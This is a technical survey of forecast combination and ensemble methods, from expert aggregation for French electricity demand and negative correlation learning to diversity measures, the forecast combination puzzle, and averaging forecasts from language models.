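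In *Ensemble Methods for Energy Forecasting*, Goude combined 50 standard regression methods, more than a dozen of them variants of linear regression. ML-Poly lowered the MAPE by 6.9% compared with the best expert on American electricity demand, but by only 1.7% on electricity prices. On prices, the combination failed when the weights stayed fixed after training, because prices did not behave as they had before. Combining just three models had lowered the MAPE of the French forecasts by about 18%. The datasets are too different for a strict comparison, but using 50 experts clearly does not guarantee a larger gain than using three.

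Aggregation also did well in a competition to forecast an unnamed area's electricity demand in early 2021, after the pandemic had changed people's habits. Two of the top three teams used it, according to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021). The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, describe their method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021). They started with several kinds of model, including a linear regression, an additive model and a neural network, and made versions that adapted to new data at different speeds.

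During the competition, quantiles of the models' forecast distributions also served as experts. An expert that always reports a high quantile is deliberately biased, but it can help when demand rises and every ordinary forecast is too low, because a convex mixture cannot exceed the highest forecast in it.

*Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) used quantiles in a similar way to forecast temperatures for the French weather service. The experts also included raw and statistically corrected versions of weather models. The corrected versions were more accurate on average, but they had to be retrained whenever the underlying weather model changed, whereas the aggregation rules updated automatically. The combined forecasts were more accurate than every individual expert and the method the American weather service uses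 to blend its models.

Models built for other locations can also serve as new experts. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) builds models for a sample of electricity substations and uses them as experts for the others, which avoids building a separate model for each one. ML-Poly then learns which of these models suit each substation.

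The French lockdown of 2020 was a harder test, because the country's past demand data contained nothing like it. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) added a few specialised experts when the lockdown began. Each new expert started with a weight of one twelfth, and the existing experts shared the rest in proportion to their previous weights. An additive model that drew on how demand had changed in Italy was among the new experts that received a high weight.

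## Training models to differ from one another

Gaillard and Goude trained each new model of French electricity demand to offset the errors of one finished model. We can also train a whole group of models to differ by including their disagreement in the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

### Negative correlation learning

Liu and Yao introduced negative correlation learning, the best-known method of this kind, in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). Rosen had earlier trained neural networks one after another, penalising each network if its errors resembled those of the networks before it. Liu and Yao trained all the networks at the same time, so that each could adjust to the others.

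One version of their penalty multiplies a network's distance from the mean forecast by the sum of the other networks' distances. With f for the network's forecast and m for the mean, it is

(f − m) × (sum of the other networks' distances from m)

All the distances add up to zero, so the second factor is always −(f − m), and the penalty equals −(f − m)². A negative penalty is a reward, so each network benefits from moving away from the mean. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, used the ambiguity decomposition to explain the effect on the ensemble. If the penalty has strength λ, the networks together minimise

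average squared error − λ × diversity

By the ambiguity decomposition, this equals

squared error of the mean + (1 − λ) × diversity

When λ is 0, the networks train separately, as in an ordinary ensemble. When λ is 1, the loss depends only on their mean forecast, so the ensemble trains as one large model. At values in between, disagreement still adds to the loss, but less than in separate training.

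Suppose three networks forecast 90, 110 and 130, and the outcome is 100. Training adjusts each forecast f in proportion to (y − f) + λ(f − m), where y is the outcome, m is the mean forecast and λ sets how strongly training pushes forecasts away from the mean. Here m is 110, so the adjustments are proportional to 10 − 20λ, −10 and −30 + 20λ, respectively.

| Forecast | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
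| 90 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| 110 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 130 | −30 | −20 | −10 |

At a strength of 0.5, training leaves the lowest forecast where it is, because its error offsets those of the others. At full strength, training moves it further from the outcome, because the mean is too high and lowering any forecast would improve it.

Brown and colleagues found a mistake in Liu and Yao's derivation of this rule. Liu and Yao treated the mean as fixed when calculating the effect of changing one forecast, then used a fact that holds only if the mean changes too. The rule they reached was still the right one for the ensemble's error.

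### Choosing the strength

If λ is above 1, disagreement lowers the loss even when it doesn't improve the mean forecast. Suppose λ is 1.1 and two networks forecast 90 and 110 when the outcome is 100. Their loss is 100 − 110 = −10. If they forecast 0 and 200 instead, it is 10,000 − 11,000 = −1,000, so training keeps pushing the forecasts apart. Brown and colleagues derived an upper limit on λ of M/(M − 1) for M networks, which is 2 for two networks and 1.11 for ten. Reeve and Brown (2018) report in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* that later work showed training diverges whenever λ is above 1.

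At a strength of exactly 1, the loss is the squared error of the combined forecast on the training data, which contain noise. The method tends to fit that noise, which *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* attributes to the lack of any other restraint on the ensemble at this strength. Lower strengths provide some restraint by requiring each network to forecast reasonably well by itself.

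Reeve and Brown proved that, for networks in which training changes only the final layer, the best strength λ is always below 1 if the data contain any noise. They also found that the sensitivity of an ensemble's forecasts to changes in the training outcomes rises with λ at an increasing rate. Sensitivity also rose with λ in experiments with deep networks. They therefore call diversity a form of "inverse regularisation", where regularisation means restricting a model so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely.

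The best strength can still be extremely close to 1, and on one dataset it differed by only about a trillionth. Reeve and Brown also tuned the strength for ensembles of 100 small networks on 20 datasets, using cross-validation, which tests each setting on training data held out from fitting. The average chosen strength ranged from 0.37 to 0.99 across the datasets. The exact value sometimes hardly matters. On one dataset, the strength averaged 0.40 when chosen by cross-validation and was 0.91 when chosen by a faster method, but the test error was 0.76 both times.

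The second form of the loss shows why most of the change happens near 1. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 only halves the penalty on disagreement, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the penalty to a tenth. Zou (2025), in *Self-Error Adjustment*, criticises the method for this uneven response and its narrow useful range. Zou's alternative directly sets how much the other networks' errors count in each network's training, relative to its own error. With ten networks and squared error, a setting of 0.09 corresponds to a λ of 0.5, and 0.47 corresponds to 0.9. Zou reports better results than the older methods on every task tested. For squared error, however, the two methods offer the same compromises between separate and fully joint training, so finer tuning of λ should achieve much of the same benefit.

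### Where the penalty helped

Brown and colleagues tested the penalty on a dataset of 6,912 chemical compounds, using networks to predict a property that affects how the body absorbs them. Twelve networks trained separately had a squared error of 0.769. Training with the penalty, at a strength equivalent to a λ of about 0.92, reduced the error to 0.587, slightly below the 0.601 of the best competing method, a Gaussian process.

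The gains were generally largest for ensembles of many simple networks. On the chemical data, 16 networks with two hidden units each, trained with the penalty, did as well as 16 networks with six hidden units each. Training with the penalty also gave better results than bagging and boosting on a standard simulated problem, but clearly worse results than either on Boston house prices. Brown and colleagues suggest that adjusting the penalty's strength was particularly useful on the simulated data because they were noisy.

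### Disagreement that cancels out

When λ is 1, the networks' forecasts can differ without increasing the training loss, as long as their mean stays the same. For example, one network can add 50 to all its forecasts while another subtracts 50. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues call this "learner collusion" in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023).

In tests on four regression datasets, diversity stayed fairly low at most values of the strength λ but rose sharply as λ approached 1, often to far more than the squared error of the combined forecast. Removing each network's constant offset typically eliminated about half of this diversity without changing the mean. Dropping some networks at random also raised the error much more when λ was near 1 than when it was lower, because the remaining networks' offsets no longer cancelled.

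On one of the four datasets, the test error hardly changed as diversity rose. Jointly trained ensembles also fitted their training data more closely than new data. Jeffares and colleagues compared separate and joint training for eight types of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and separate training did better for all eight. Five networks of one common design, ResNet-18, classified 68.1% of test images correctly after separate training and 62.7% after joint training.

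In most of their experiments, the problem appeared only when training was almost fully joint, so they consider partly joint training worth investigating. Their results also show that high diversity during training does not mean an ensemble has learned anything useful.

### Boosting diversity

*Boosting diversity in regression ensembles* (Bourel, Cugliari and colleagues, 2024) introduced BoDi, a version of boosting that also rewards each new predictor for differing from earlier ones. It gives up some accuracy in the individual predictors to improve the ensemble.

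For an outcome y, a forecast f and the mean c of the earlier predictors' forecasts, the cost is

½(y − f)² − (k/2)(f − c)²

where k is the strength of the reward. To find the forecast with the lowest cost, we differentiate with respect to f, which gives (1 − k)f − (y − kc), and set this to zero:

f = (y − kc)/(1 − k)

This is the offsetting target used for French electricity, with c in place of the existing expert's forecast and k in place of g. Negative correlation learning has the same target if c is the current mean forecast of all the networks, held fixed.

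The second derivative of the cost is 1 − k, so the formula gives a minimum only if k is below 1. If k is 1, the squared terms in f cancel and the cost becomes a straight line, which has no minimum unless c equals the outcome. If k is above 1, the formula gives the forecast with the highest cost, and moving away from it in either direction lowers the cost without limit.

BoDi takes small steps towards the target instead of fitting it directly:

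1. Split the training cases at random into two parts, and fit a first model to one part. Its forecast is the first predictor, F.
2. For each case in the other part, calculate the correction (y − F) + k(F − c). Ordinary boosting uses only y − F.
3. Fit a new model that predicts these corrections from the inputs.
4. Add a small fraction of the new model's forecast, such as 8%, to F. The result is the next predictor.
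5. Update c, draw a new random split, and return to step 2.

In round m, the algorithm multiplies k by 1 − 1/m, so the reward is slightly weaker in early rounds.

Suppose the outcome is 100, c is 108, and F has reached 104. With k = 0.5, the correction is −4 − 2 = −6, compared with −4 in ordinary boosting. When F reaches 100, the correction in ordinary boosting is 0, but BoDi's is still −4. The next predictors therefore tend to fall below the outcome and offset the earlier ones, which were too high.

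The algorithm outputs the mean of all the predictors as its final predictor, along with the whole sequence of predictors, which an aggregation rule could use as experts. Bourel and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, training approaches the lowest cost that any combination of the chosen type of model can achieve. They state the result for k up to and including 1, but it requires k below 1, because at 1 the cost may have no minimum. They also point out that the result is about optimisation and doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts on new data. The default k in the R package is 1, according to R Documentation's *Diversity Boosting Algorithm*, so users need to set a lower value for the result to apply.

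### Simulated data and French demand

In *Generating experts by boosting diversity*, Poggi, Bourel and colleagues first tested BoDi on simulated data with ten inputs, only five of which affected the outcome. They trained on 200 cases, tested on 1,000, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Starting from a random forest, BoDi lowered the squared error by about 3 after at least 100 rounds. Some of that gain came from boosting itself, since ordinary boosting also improved the forest considerably. With k set to 1.5, the algorithm diverged after 100 rounds.

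Bourel and colleagues also started from stumps, trees with a single split, and from purely random forests, whose trees choose their splits without regard to the outcome. Ordinary random forests gave the lowest final error, but BoDi improved purely random forests by much more. They found that purely random forests also produced more diverse predictors, and that a k of 0.9 worked better for these forests than 0.5 or 0.

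The French data covered half-hourly national electricity demand from January 2012 to 15 March 2020, together with average temperature. Bourel and colleagues trained on the data through August 2019, tested on the rest, and excluded holidays. With either kind of forest, BoDi with a k of 0.9 had a lower RMSE than ordinary boosting.

The final predictor was more accurate than the mean of the whole sequence, although the reward for diversity is meant to improve the mean. The earliest predictors may have been too inaccurate to be given equal weight. Bourel and colleagues suggest trying weights that adapt to recent performance, which might make better use of the sequence. The test covered only one autumn and winter, so it doesn't show that 0.9 would be best in other years.

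### Gains and losses on seven datasets

Bourel and colleagues also compared the methods on seven standard datasets. The table shows the median RMSE when they started from a random forest, with the datasets in order of size.

| Dataset | Cases | Forest alone | Ordinary boosting | BoDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 153 | 15.02 | 14.80 | 15.22 |
| Baseball salaries | 322 | 267.89 | 267.46 | 273.86 |
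| Ozone | 366 | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.04 |
| Car seat sales | 400 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 3.10 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| College | 777 | 994.73 | 1,027.18 | 1,010.88 |
| Bikeshare | 8,645 | 47.73 | 42.66 | 37.98 |

On Bikeshare, which records bicycle rentals, ordinary boosting lowered the forest's error by 11% and BoDi by 20%. On Ozone, ordinary boosting made almost no difference and BoDi was slightly worse than the forest alone. BoDi was less accurate than the plain forest on four of the seven datasets, including College, where it beat ordinary boosting.

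Bourel and colleagues explain that BoDi does better than boosting when the data and the type of model allow it to create diversity, and otherwise performs about the same. We would need to run the algorithm to find out whether they do, so the size of the dataset may be a better guide in advance. With random forests, BoDi beat ordinary boosting on the four largest datasets and lost on the three smallest. Across all four types of model tested, it won 13 of 16 comparisons on the larger datasets and only 2 of 12 on the smaller ones. This fits Reeve and Brown's finding that encouraging diversity makes an ensemble more sensitive to its training data, although seven datasets are too few to establish a rule.

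The starting model also matters. With purely random forests, BoDi beat ordinary boosting on six of the seven datasets. On Ozone, its error of 3.91 was the lowest of any method tried. On Bikeshare, it lowered the error of purely random forests from 70.89 to 52.26, a larger gain than with ordinary forests, but an ordinary forest without boosting was still more accurate.

### Confident classifiers

Much larger networks often perform worse when training rewards disagreement. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles, most with four networks each, to classify images. They used four measures of disagreement and varied how strongly training rewarded or penalized it.

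Rewarding disagreement significantly reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and improved it in only 10%. It improved most ensembles of small networks (73% by one count, 78% by another). On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with no reward to 70.2% with a strong one. Penalising disagreement usually harmed ensembles of small networks, but it did little harm to ensembles of large ones and sometimes helped them.

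Abe and colleagues argue that this happens because large classifiers are usually confident and correct. If four networks all give the right answer a probability of 0.98, they can't disagree much unless some become less confident. If two drop to 0.80, the mean falls to 0.89. Even if the other two rose to 1, the mean would be only 0.90.

The reward for disagreement would do less harm if it affected only the images that the ensemble gets wrong, but no one can tell during training which new images those will be. Abe and colleagues found that most of the images with the greatest extra disagreement were ones that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. This was also true of small networks, but they are wrong or unsure more often, so disagreement can offset more errors.

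The pattern extended beyond images. On a table of numerical data, the reward made the largest networks worse and the smallest ones better at every strength.

### Does the same problem affect forecasts?

This mechanism mostly doesn't apply to point forecasts. Unlike a probability, a forecast of electricity demand has no upper limit, so forecasts of 95 and 105 can still average 100. To test this, Abe and colleagues trained large networks on image labels with squared error, and rewarding disagreement improved 12 of the 16 ensembles. This supports their explanation, but image labels are much less noisy than demand or inflation, so the result doesn't show that the reward would improve forecasts of either.

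Probability forecasts of yes/no events can have the same problem as the classifiers when the right probability is close to 0 or 1. If the right probability is 0.6, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 have the right mean. If it is 0.98, there is almost no room above it, so more disagreement will usually pull the mean down. A model that forecasts which of a bank's customers will default next month would be at risk, because the right probability is close to 0 for nearly all of them. The risk is smaller for elections that could go either way.

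Very flexible models cause a further problem, even for point forecasts. If every network can fit the training outcomes exactly, then for any λ below 1 the loss is lowest only when they all do so, and therefore agree on every training case. They have no training errors left to offset, so the penalty does little to shape how they differ on new cases. Simpler models leave systematic errors that others can learn to offset, which may be why Brown and colleagues saw the largest gains with small networks.

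Later work on language models has not found a clear benefit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models were trained one after another with a version of negative correlation learning. On data unlike the training data, the resulting ensembles did not differ significantly from ensembles whose members varied only by chance, possibly because a language model assigns probabilities to thousands of possible next words, so models can differ in many ways that don't affect the answer. The experiment tested how well the models predicted text, not future events.

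The idea can also apply to the weights of existing experts. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* (2026) proposes a form of exponential weighting that scores each expert on past squared error and on how far its forecasts differ from the consensus. This avoids retraining the models, but an expert can differ from the consensus by being wrong, so the strength of the diversity term still needs testing.

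Anyone who trains models to differ should include zero among the diversity strengths they test and compare the results on data from after the training period. It is also worth measuring the combined error with a few models removed. If it rises sharply, the models' errors probably cancel only when all the models are present, and losing one in daily use could ruin the forecast.

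## Measuring diversity and choosing which experts to keep

An organiser who can't build or retrain experts can still choose which existing ones to use and how much weight to give each. The best choice depends on whose errors offset one another, which is hard to measure.

### What the measures miss

If two experts forecast f and g on each of H occasions, the mean squared distance between their forecasts is

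(1/H) × sum of (f − g)²

Let a and b be the two experts' errors on each occasion, minus each expert's own average error. Their error correlation is

(sum of a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Unlike the distance, the correlation needs past outcomes, and a reliable estimate needs many of them.

The two measures are related, because the outcome cancels when we subtract one expert's error from the other's, leaving the difference between their forecasts. If both experts have the same bias and the same error variance v, the mean squared distance is 2v(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their errors. A distance of 50 could therefore mean uncorrelated errors with a variance of 25, or errors with a variance of 250 and a correlation of 0.9, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

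The table shows the errors of three pairs of experts on four occasions. Every pair disagrees by 8 every time.

| First expert's errors | Second expert's errors | Mean squared distance | Error correlation | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +24, −16, +16, −24 | +16, −24, +24, −16 | 64 | 0.92 | 400 |
| +24, +16, +24, +16 | +16, +24, +16, +24 | 64 | −1 | 400 |
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | −4, +4, −4, +4 | 64 | −1 | 0 |

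The first pair constantly disagree, but they share an error of 20, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, which averaging doesn't reduce. The high correlation shows this shared error. The second pair both forecast 20 too high on average, which the correlation can't show because correlation doesn't measure bias. An organiser who relies on correlations should therefore check the biases too.

The diversity term in the ambiguity decomposition is the sum of the mean squared distances between all pairs of experts, divided by the square of the number of experts. This is one reason Wang, Kang and Li prefer distance to correlation in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022). They also object that correlations can't meaningfully be averaged over pairs. That is true when experts differ in accuracy, but covariances can be averaged, as in Ueda and Nakano's formula.

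There is no such natural choice for classifiers. In 2003 Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten measures of diversity and found that none stood out as the best predictor of an ensemble's accuracy. Wood and colleagues later proved that with voting, the benefit of disagreement depends on the right answer, which helps explain this result.

### Which experts to drop

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) examined why some combinations did better than others in the M4 competition. They emphasised diversity and robustness. A method is robust here if its accuracy varies little from one series to the next. A method that is good on average can still produce an occasional absurd forecast that distorts the mean. According to Wang, Kang and Li, Lichtendahl and Winkler screened out inaccurate methods and methods whose errors were highly correlated.

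Wang, Kang and Li object to applying these screens separately, because an inaccurate expert's error may offset the errors of the others. In their example, four experts forecast −5, 1, 2 and 4, the outcome is 0, and we can keep only three of the experts.

| Experts kept | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 (most accurate) | 7 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| −5, 2, 4 (most diverse) | 15 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
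| −5, 1, 4 (best) | 14 | 14 | 0 |

An accuracy screen would remove the expert who said −5, although every good combination includes that forecast.

Their own algorithm, RAD, considers robustness, accuracy and diversity together:

1. Hold back the most recent part of the series, fit each model to the rest, and forecast the part held back.
2. Calculate how much the size of each model's errors varies over that period. Drop any model whose variance is above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of these variances across the models.
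3. For the models that remain, calculate the average squared error minus the diversity.
4. Repeat the calculation with each model left out in turn, and drop the model whose removal gives the lowest result.
5. Return to step 4 until the improvement is below 5% or only two models are left.

The quantity in step 3 is the squared error of the mean forecast. The algorithm therefore drops whichever model's removal would most have improved the combined forecast in the held-back period, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give diversity. It is also quick, because with 15 models it compares at most 117 smaller ensembles of the 32,752 possible ensembles of two or more models.

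Wang, Kang and Li tested this on 103,826 series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions. They started with 6 or 15 forms of exponential smoothing and averaged the forecasts from those they kept, with equal weights. They measured the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average size of the errors by that of a naive forecast on past data.

| What decides which models to drop | MASE |
|---|---|
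| Nothing (keep all models) | 1.570 |
| Robustness | 1.533 |
| Accuracy | 1.519 |
| Diversity | 1.749 |
| All three (RAD) | 1.518 |

Choosing models for diversity alone made the forecasts 11% worse than keeping every model. Considering all three properties lowered the error by 3%, but almost all of that reduction came from removing inaccurate models. On the M3 series, keeping every model gave an error of 1.387, slightly lower than choosing by accuracy alone (1.401) or by RAD (1.399).

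To decide when to consider diversity, Wang, Kang and Li divide the pool's diversity by its average squared error, which gives the share of that error that averaging removes. They recommend selecting on accuracy alone when this share is below 0.2 and using RAD when it is above 0.5. Following this advice makes little difference, though. Where the two methods kept different models, RAD was more accurate on 49% of the series with a low share, 53% of those in the middle and 50.5% of those with a high share.

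### The forecast combination puzzle

Since a weight of zero removes an expert, the best weights should be at least as good as the best selection. In practice, equal weights often beat carefully estimated ones. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Stock and Watson found that the best weighting schemes often made little or no use of the data.

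The usual explanation is that a short record gives poor estimates of the experts' variances and correlations. With ten experts, there are ten variances and 45 covariances to estimate, and small errors in these can change the weights a lot.

The problem arises even with two experts. Suppose they are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations of 10 and 11, and the true correlation between their errors is 0.8. Bates and Granger's formula gives the weaker expert a weight of 0.27. With a record of 20 occasions and normally distributed errors, the measured correlation will fall between about 0.55 and 0.92 in 95% of cases. The table shows the weights an organiser would choose at each end of that range if she knew both standard deviations exactly and had to estimate only the correlation. It also shows the expected squared error for each set of weights.

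| Measured correlation | Weight of the weaker expert | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 97.5 |
| 0.80 (correct) | 0.27 | 96.8 |
| 0.92 | −0.06 | 101.7 |
| None needed (equal weights) | 0.50 | 99.3 |

At 0.92, the weights do worse than equal weights or the better expert alone, whose squared error is 100. In practice she would also have to estimate the standard deviations. About a quarter of records this short would make the weaker expert look like the better one. If her estimates exactly reversed the two standard deviations, the weaker expert would get a weight of 0.73 and the squared error would be 106.6.

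Finding the right weights also improves accuracy little here. Any weight between 0.03 and 0.5 for the weaker expert keeps the squared error within 3% of the minimum. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) similarly concludes that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before the difference in accuracy is meaningful.

Elliott and Liao compare the possible gain from using the correct weights with the error added by estimating them. Even in favourable conditions, estimating weights for m experts from T occasions raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. For the two experts above and 20 occasions, that is 5%, while the correct weights would improve on equal weights by only 2.5%. Estimating the weights therefore reduces the expected error only with more than about 40 occasions, or ten years of quarterly forecasts.

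They then generated many random sets of positive error correlations for equally accurate experts, leaving out any for which the best weights would be negative. For most sets, equal weights were less than 5% worse than the best weights. With seven experts and 100 occasions, nearly every possible gain from using the best weights was smaller than the loss from having to estimate them, and with 200 occasions about 90% were. With real forecasts from 6,648 groups of three economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, equal weights beat estimated weights on new data only about half the time.

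Equal weights are optimal when the variance of an expert's errors plus their covariances with everyone else's errors comes to the same total for every expert. Every expert's error then has the same covariance with the error of the mean, so moving weight from one expert to another can't help. The correlations don't all have to be equal. For example, equal weights are optimal for four equally accurate experts around a table if each expert's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of both neighbours and 0.4 with those of the person opposite. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, call this condition the "Golden Criterion" and believe that earlier work missed it, but Elliott and Liao credit it to a 2016 textbook.

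### Shrinking the weights

A compromise is to shrink the estimated weights towards equality. With a shrinkage of λ, each expert's weight is

λ × equal weight + (1 − λ) × estimated weight

In the example with two experts, shrinking the weights halfway toward equal weights changes the weaker expert's weight from 0.40 to 0.45 in one case and from −0.06 to 0.22 in the other. The squared errors become 98.3 and 96.9, respectively. Shrinkage slightly increases the error in the first case and removes nearly all the excess error in the second, and both errors are lower than with equal weights.

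Clemen and Winkler proposed a Bayesian version in 1986. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007), it pulls the weights towards equality but lets the data move them away. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Qian, Rolling and colleagues include the simple average as another candidate forecast, so that a weighting rule can fall back on it.

Feng and colleagues choose λ from data. They estimate the best weights in one period and test them in a later one. Their formula amounts to treating the equally weighted and optimised combinations as two experts. Let E and O be the squared errors of these two combinations in the later period, and D the mean squared distance between them. By the ambiguity decomposition, the squared error after shrinkage is

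λE + (1 − λ)O − λ(1 − λ)D

Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ = 1/2 + (O − E)/(2D)

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. If E is 100, O is 110 and D is 40, λ is 0.625 and the squared error is 94.4, lower than that of either combination.

They tried this on forecasts of how much more American shares would earn than Treasury bills, combining 13 regressions with one predictor each. For returns one month ahead between 2007 and 2019, their method's squared error was up to 5.4% lower than that of forecasting the historical average, while equal and optimised weights both did worse than that benchmark. The advantage didn't extend to longer horizons. Six months ahead, their method often did worse than the historical average, and at one and two years the optimised weights were among the best methods. The results also varied with how they split the data. One split used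 only 12 months to estimate 13 weights, so few that the weights can fit those months perfectly.

Equal weights are a poor target for shrinkage when the pool contains many near-copies. Elliott and Liao simulated two pools of eight equally accurate experts with 100 past occasions. In one pool, two experts had independent errors and the other six gave almost identical forecasts that added nothing to those two. In the other, seven were independent and one was redundant. They compared the usual methods with a search for the subset whose simple average had the lowest past error.

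| Method | Squared error, two independent experts | Squared error, seven independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated best weights | 1.614 | 1.230 |
| Equal weights | 1.735 | 1.156 |
| Shrinkage | 1.702 | 1.155 |
| Equal weights on the best subset | 1.530 | 1.214 |
| True best weights | 1.500 | 1.143 |

Searching for a subset of experts worked very well when most of the pool was redundant, but made the combined forecast worse when it wasn't. The mean squared distance between experts' forecasts can help an organiser tell which case she has, because near-copies have distances close to zero whatever the outcomes. She can merge the copies into one expert and then use equal or slightly shrunken weights for the rest.

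### Setting weights from disagreement

In *Forecast with Forecasts*, Kang, Cao and colleagues use the disagreement among forecasts to choose their weights. They applied eight standard methods to each of the 100,000 M4 series. For each of the 28 pairs of methods, they calculated the squared distance between the upper limits of the two prediction intervals and between the lower limits, then scaled these distances to make series of different sizes comparable. A boosting algorithm learned how the 56 distances relate to the weights that would have worked best on held-back data. For a new series, the weights depend only on how its eight forecasts differ, but the algorithm needs past errors from other series to learn the relationship.

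The resulting MASE was 18.7% lower than with equal weights. The reduction was 9% to 17% on yearly, quarterly and monthly data, and 45% to 74% on weekly, daily and hourly data. Equal weights were easy to beat because three of the eight methods did little more than repeat an earlier value or extend a straight line. In a second test, on monthly sales of 955 food products, the improvement over equal weights was only 2%.

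FFORMA, the runner-up in the M4 competition, is a more demanding comparison. It sets weights from 42 features of a series' history, such as the strength of its trend. Using disagreement instead gave a MASE of 1.548, against 1.559 for FFORMA, and the two methods' average ranks did not differ significantly. Disagreement is therefore about as informative as the 42 historical features, and it is easier to calculate.

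The reason may be that the pattern of disagreement helps the algorithm predict which methods will be accurate. If seven methods agree about a series and the eighth is far away, for example, the eighth is probably wrong. Offsetting errors may matter little, because in training the algorithm minimises the weighted average of the methods' individual errors. That average leaves out the diversity term of the ambiguity decomposition, so it is no lower when the methods err in opposite directions.

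Two newer proposals reward diversity directly. Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, define an expert's scaled diversity as

(sum of squared distances from this expert to the others) / (the same sum, added up over all experts)

For forecasts of 90, 110 and 130, the scaled diversities are 0.42, 0.17 and 0.42. Each expert's score depends on its previous score, its scaled diversity and chance, and its weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. A particle filter keeps 1,000 guesses about the scores and about how strongly diversity should affect them. After each outcome, it favours the guesses that would have forecast that outcome best.

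For oil prices one month ahead, the filter with diversity had an RMSE of 1.34, compared with 1.51 for a similar filter without diversity and 2.24 for equal weights. Adding diversity lowered the RMSE from 0.252 to 0.227 for American inflation, but only from 0.628 to 0.619 for economic growth. These figures may overstate the filters' accuracy. The printed algorithm updates the weights with each outcome before forecasting that same outcome. If the tests followed that order, both filters had information that no real forecaster would have. Luo and colleagues also searched for the starting values that gave the best scores, seemingly on the test data, which would favour the version with diversity because it has an extra value to tune.

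In *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination*, Nuthanakaluva and Gaddam tested two versions of a diversity term they based on negative correlation learning. The symmetric version improves an expert's score by the squared distance between its forecast and the mean forecast. The directional version rewards forecasts above the mean and penalises those below it, so it favours high forecasts more than diverse ones.

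They first combined 41 entries to the M4 competition, dividing the series into nine groups by frequency and level of disagreement. The symmetric version came first in three groups and the directional version in two. Simpler methods, such as the median and weights based on past errors, came first in the other four. They then ran three tests that imitated daily use, on road traffic, electricity demand and solar power. The same rule without a diversity term had 0.2% to 0.5% lower squared error than the symmetric version in all three. The directional version won on traffic, but by less than 0.001%.

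The symmetric version rewards distance from the mean in either direction. If the outcome is 100 and the mean forecast is 104, experts who forecast 96 and 112 get the same bonus, although only the first would have improved the combination. The gradient trick that Gaillard and Goude used to forecast French electricity demand distinguishes between them because it takes the outcome into account.

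## Combining forecasts from language models

Forecasts from language models cost very little. Spiro collected 1,704 of them in a study where model use cost about $20 to $30. Getting forecasts with different errors is harder, because repeated forecasts from one model resemble each other and rival companies train their models on much of the same public text.

In an early test, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, put 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They asked each model three times and took the median of the forecasts. This median did not differ significantly from that of the tournament's human crowd, to which 925 people contributed. An earlier study had found GPT-4 alone no more accurate than assigning 50% to every question.

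With 31 questions, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Some of the 12 models were also closely related, such as GPT-4 with and without web search. Like Spiro's models, the 12 leaned towards "yes" overall. Their average forecast was significantly above 50%, although only about half of the questions resolved "yes".

Performance has improved since then. Several systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the systems may use search, fine-tuning and ensembles, so the ranking doesn't show how much combining forecasts contributed.

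### Repeated runs of one system

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs ten times on each question. Each run searches the news independently and gives a probability. The probabilities differ because the runs find different articles, start from different base rates, or vary by chance. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the Brier score fell sharply as the number of runs rose from one to five, but only modestly from five to 15.

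The table shows several ways of using ten runs on a set of ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Another model reads all ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Another model searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean, then recalibrated | 0.1076 |

Averaging lowered the score by 3.6%. Since ten experts achieve 90% of the reduction that an unlimited number would, more runs could not have lowered it much below 0.1135. Leaving bias aside, these figures imply that the errors of two runs had a correlation of about 0.96.

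The model that searched for more facts did slightly better than that limit, which is possible because it added information instead of only averaging. It replaced the mean only when its confidence in the correction was high. A model that read the ten forecasts without searching further did worse than their mean because it tended to give outliers too much weight.

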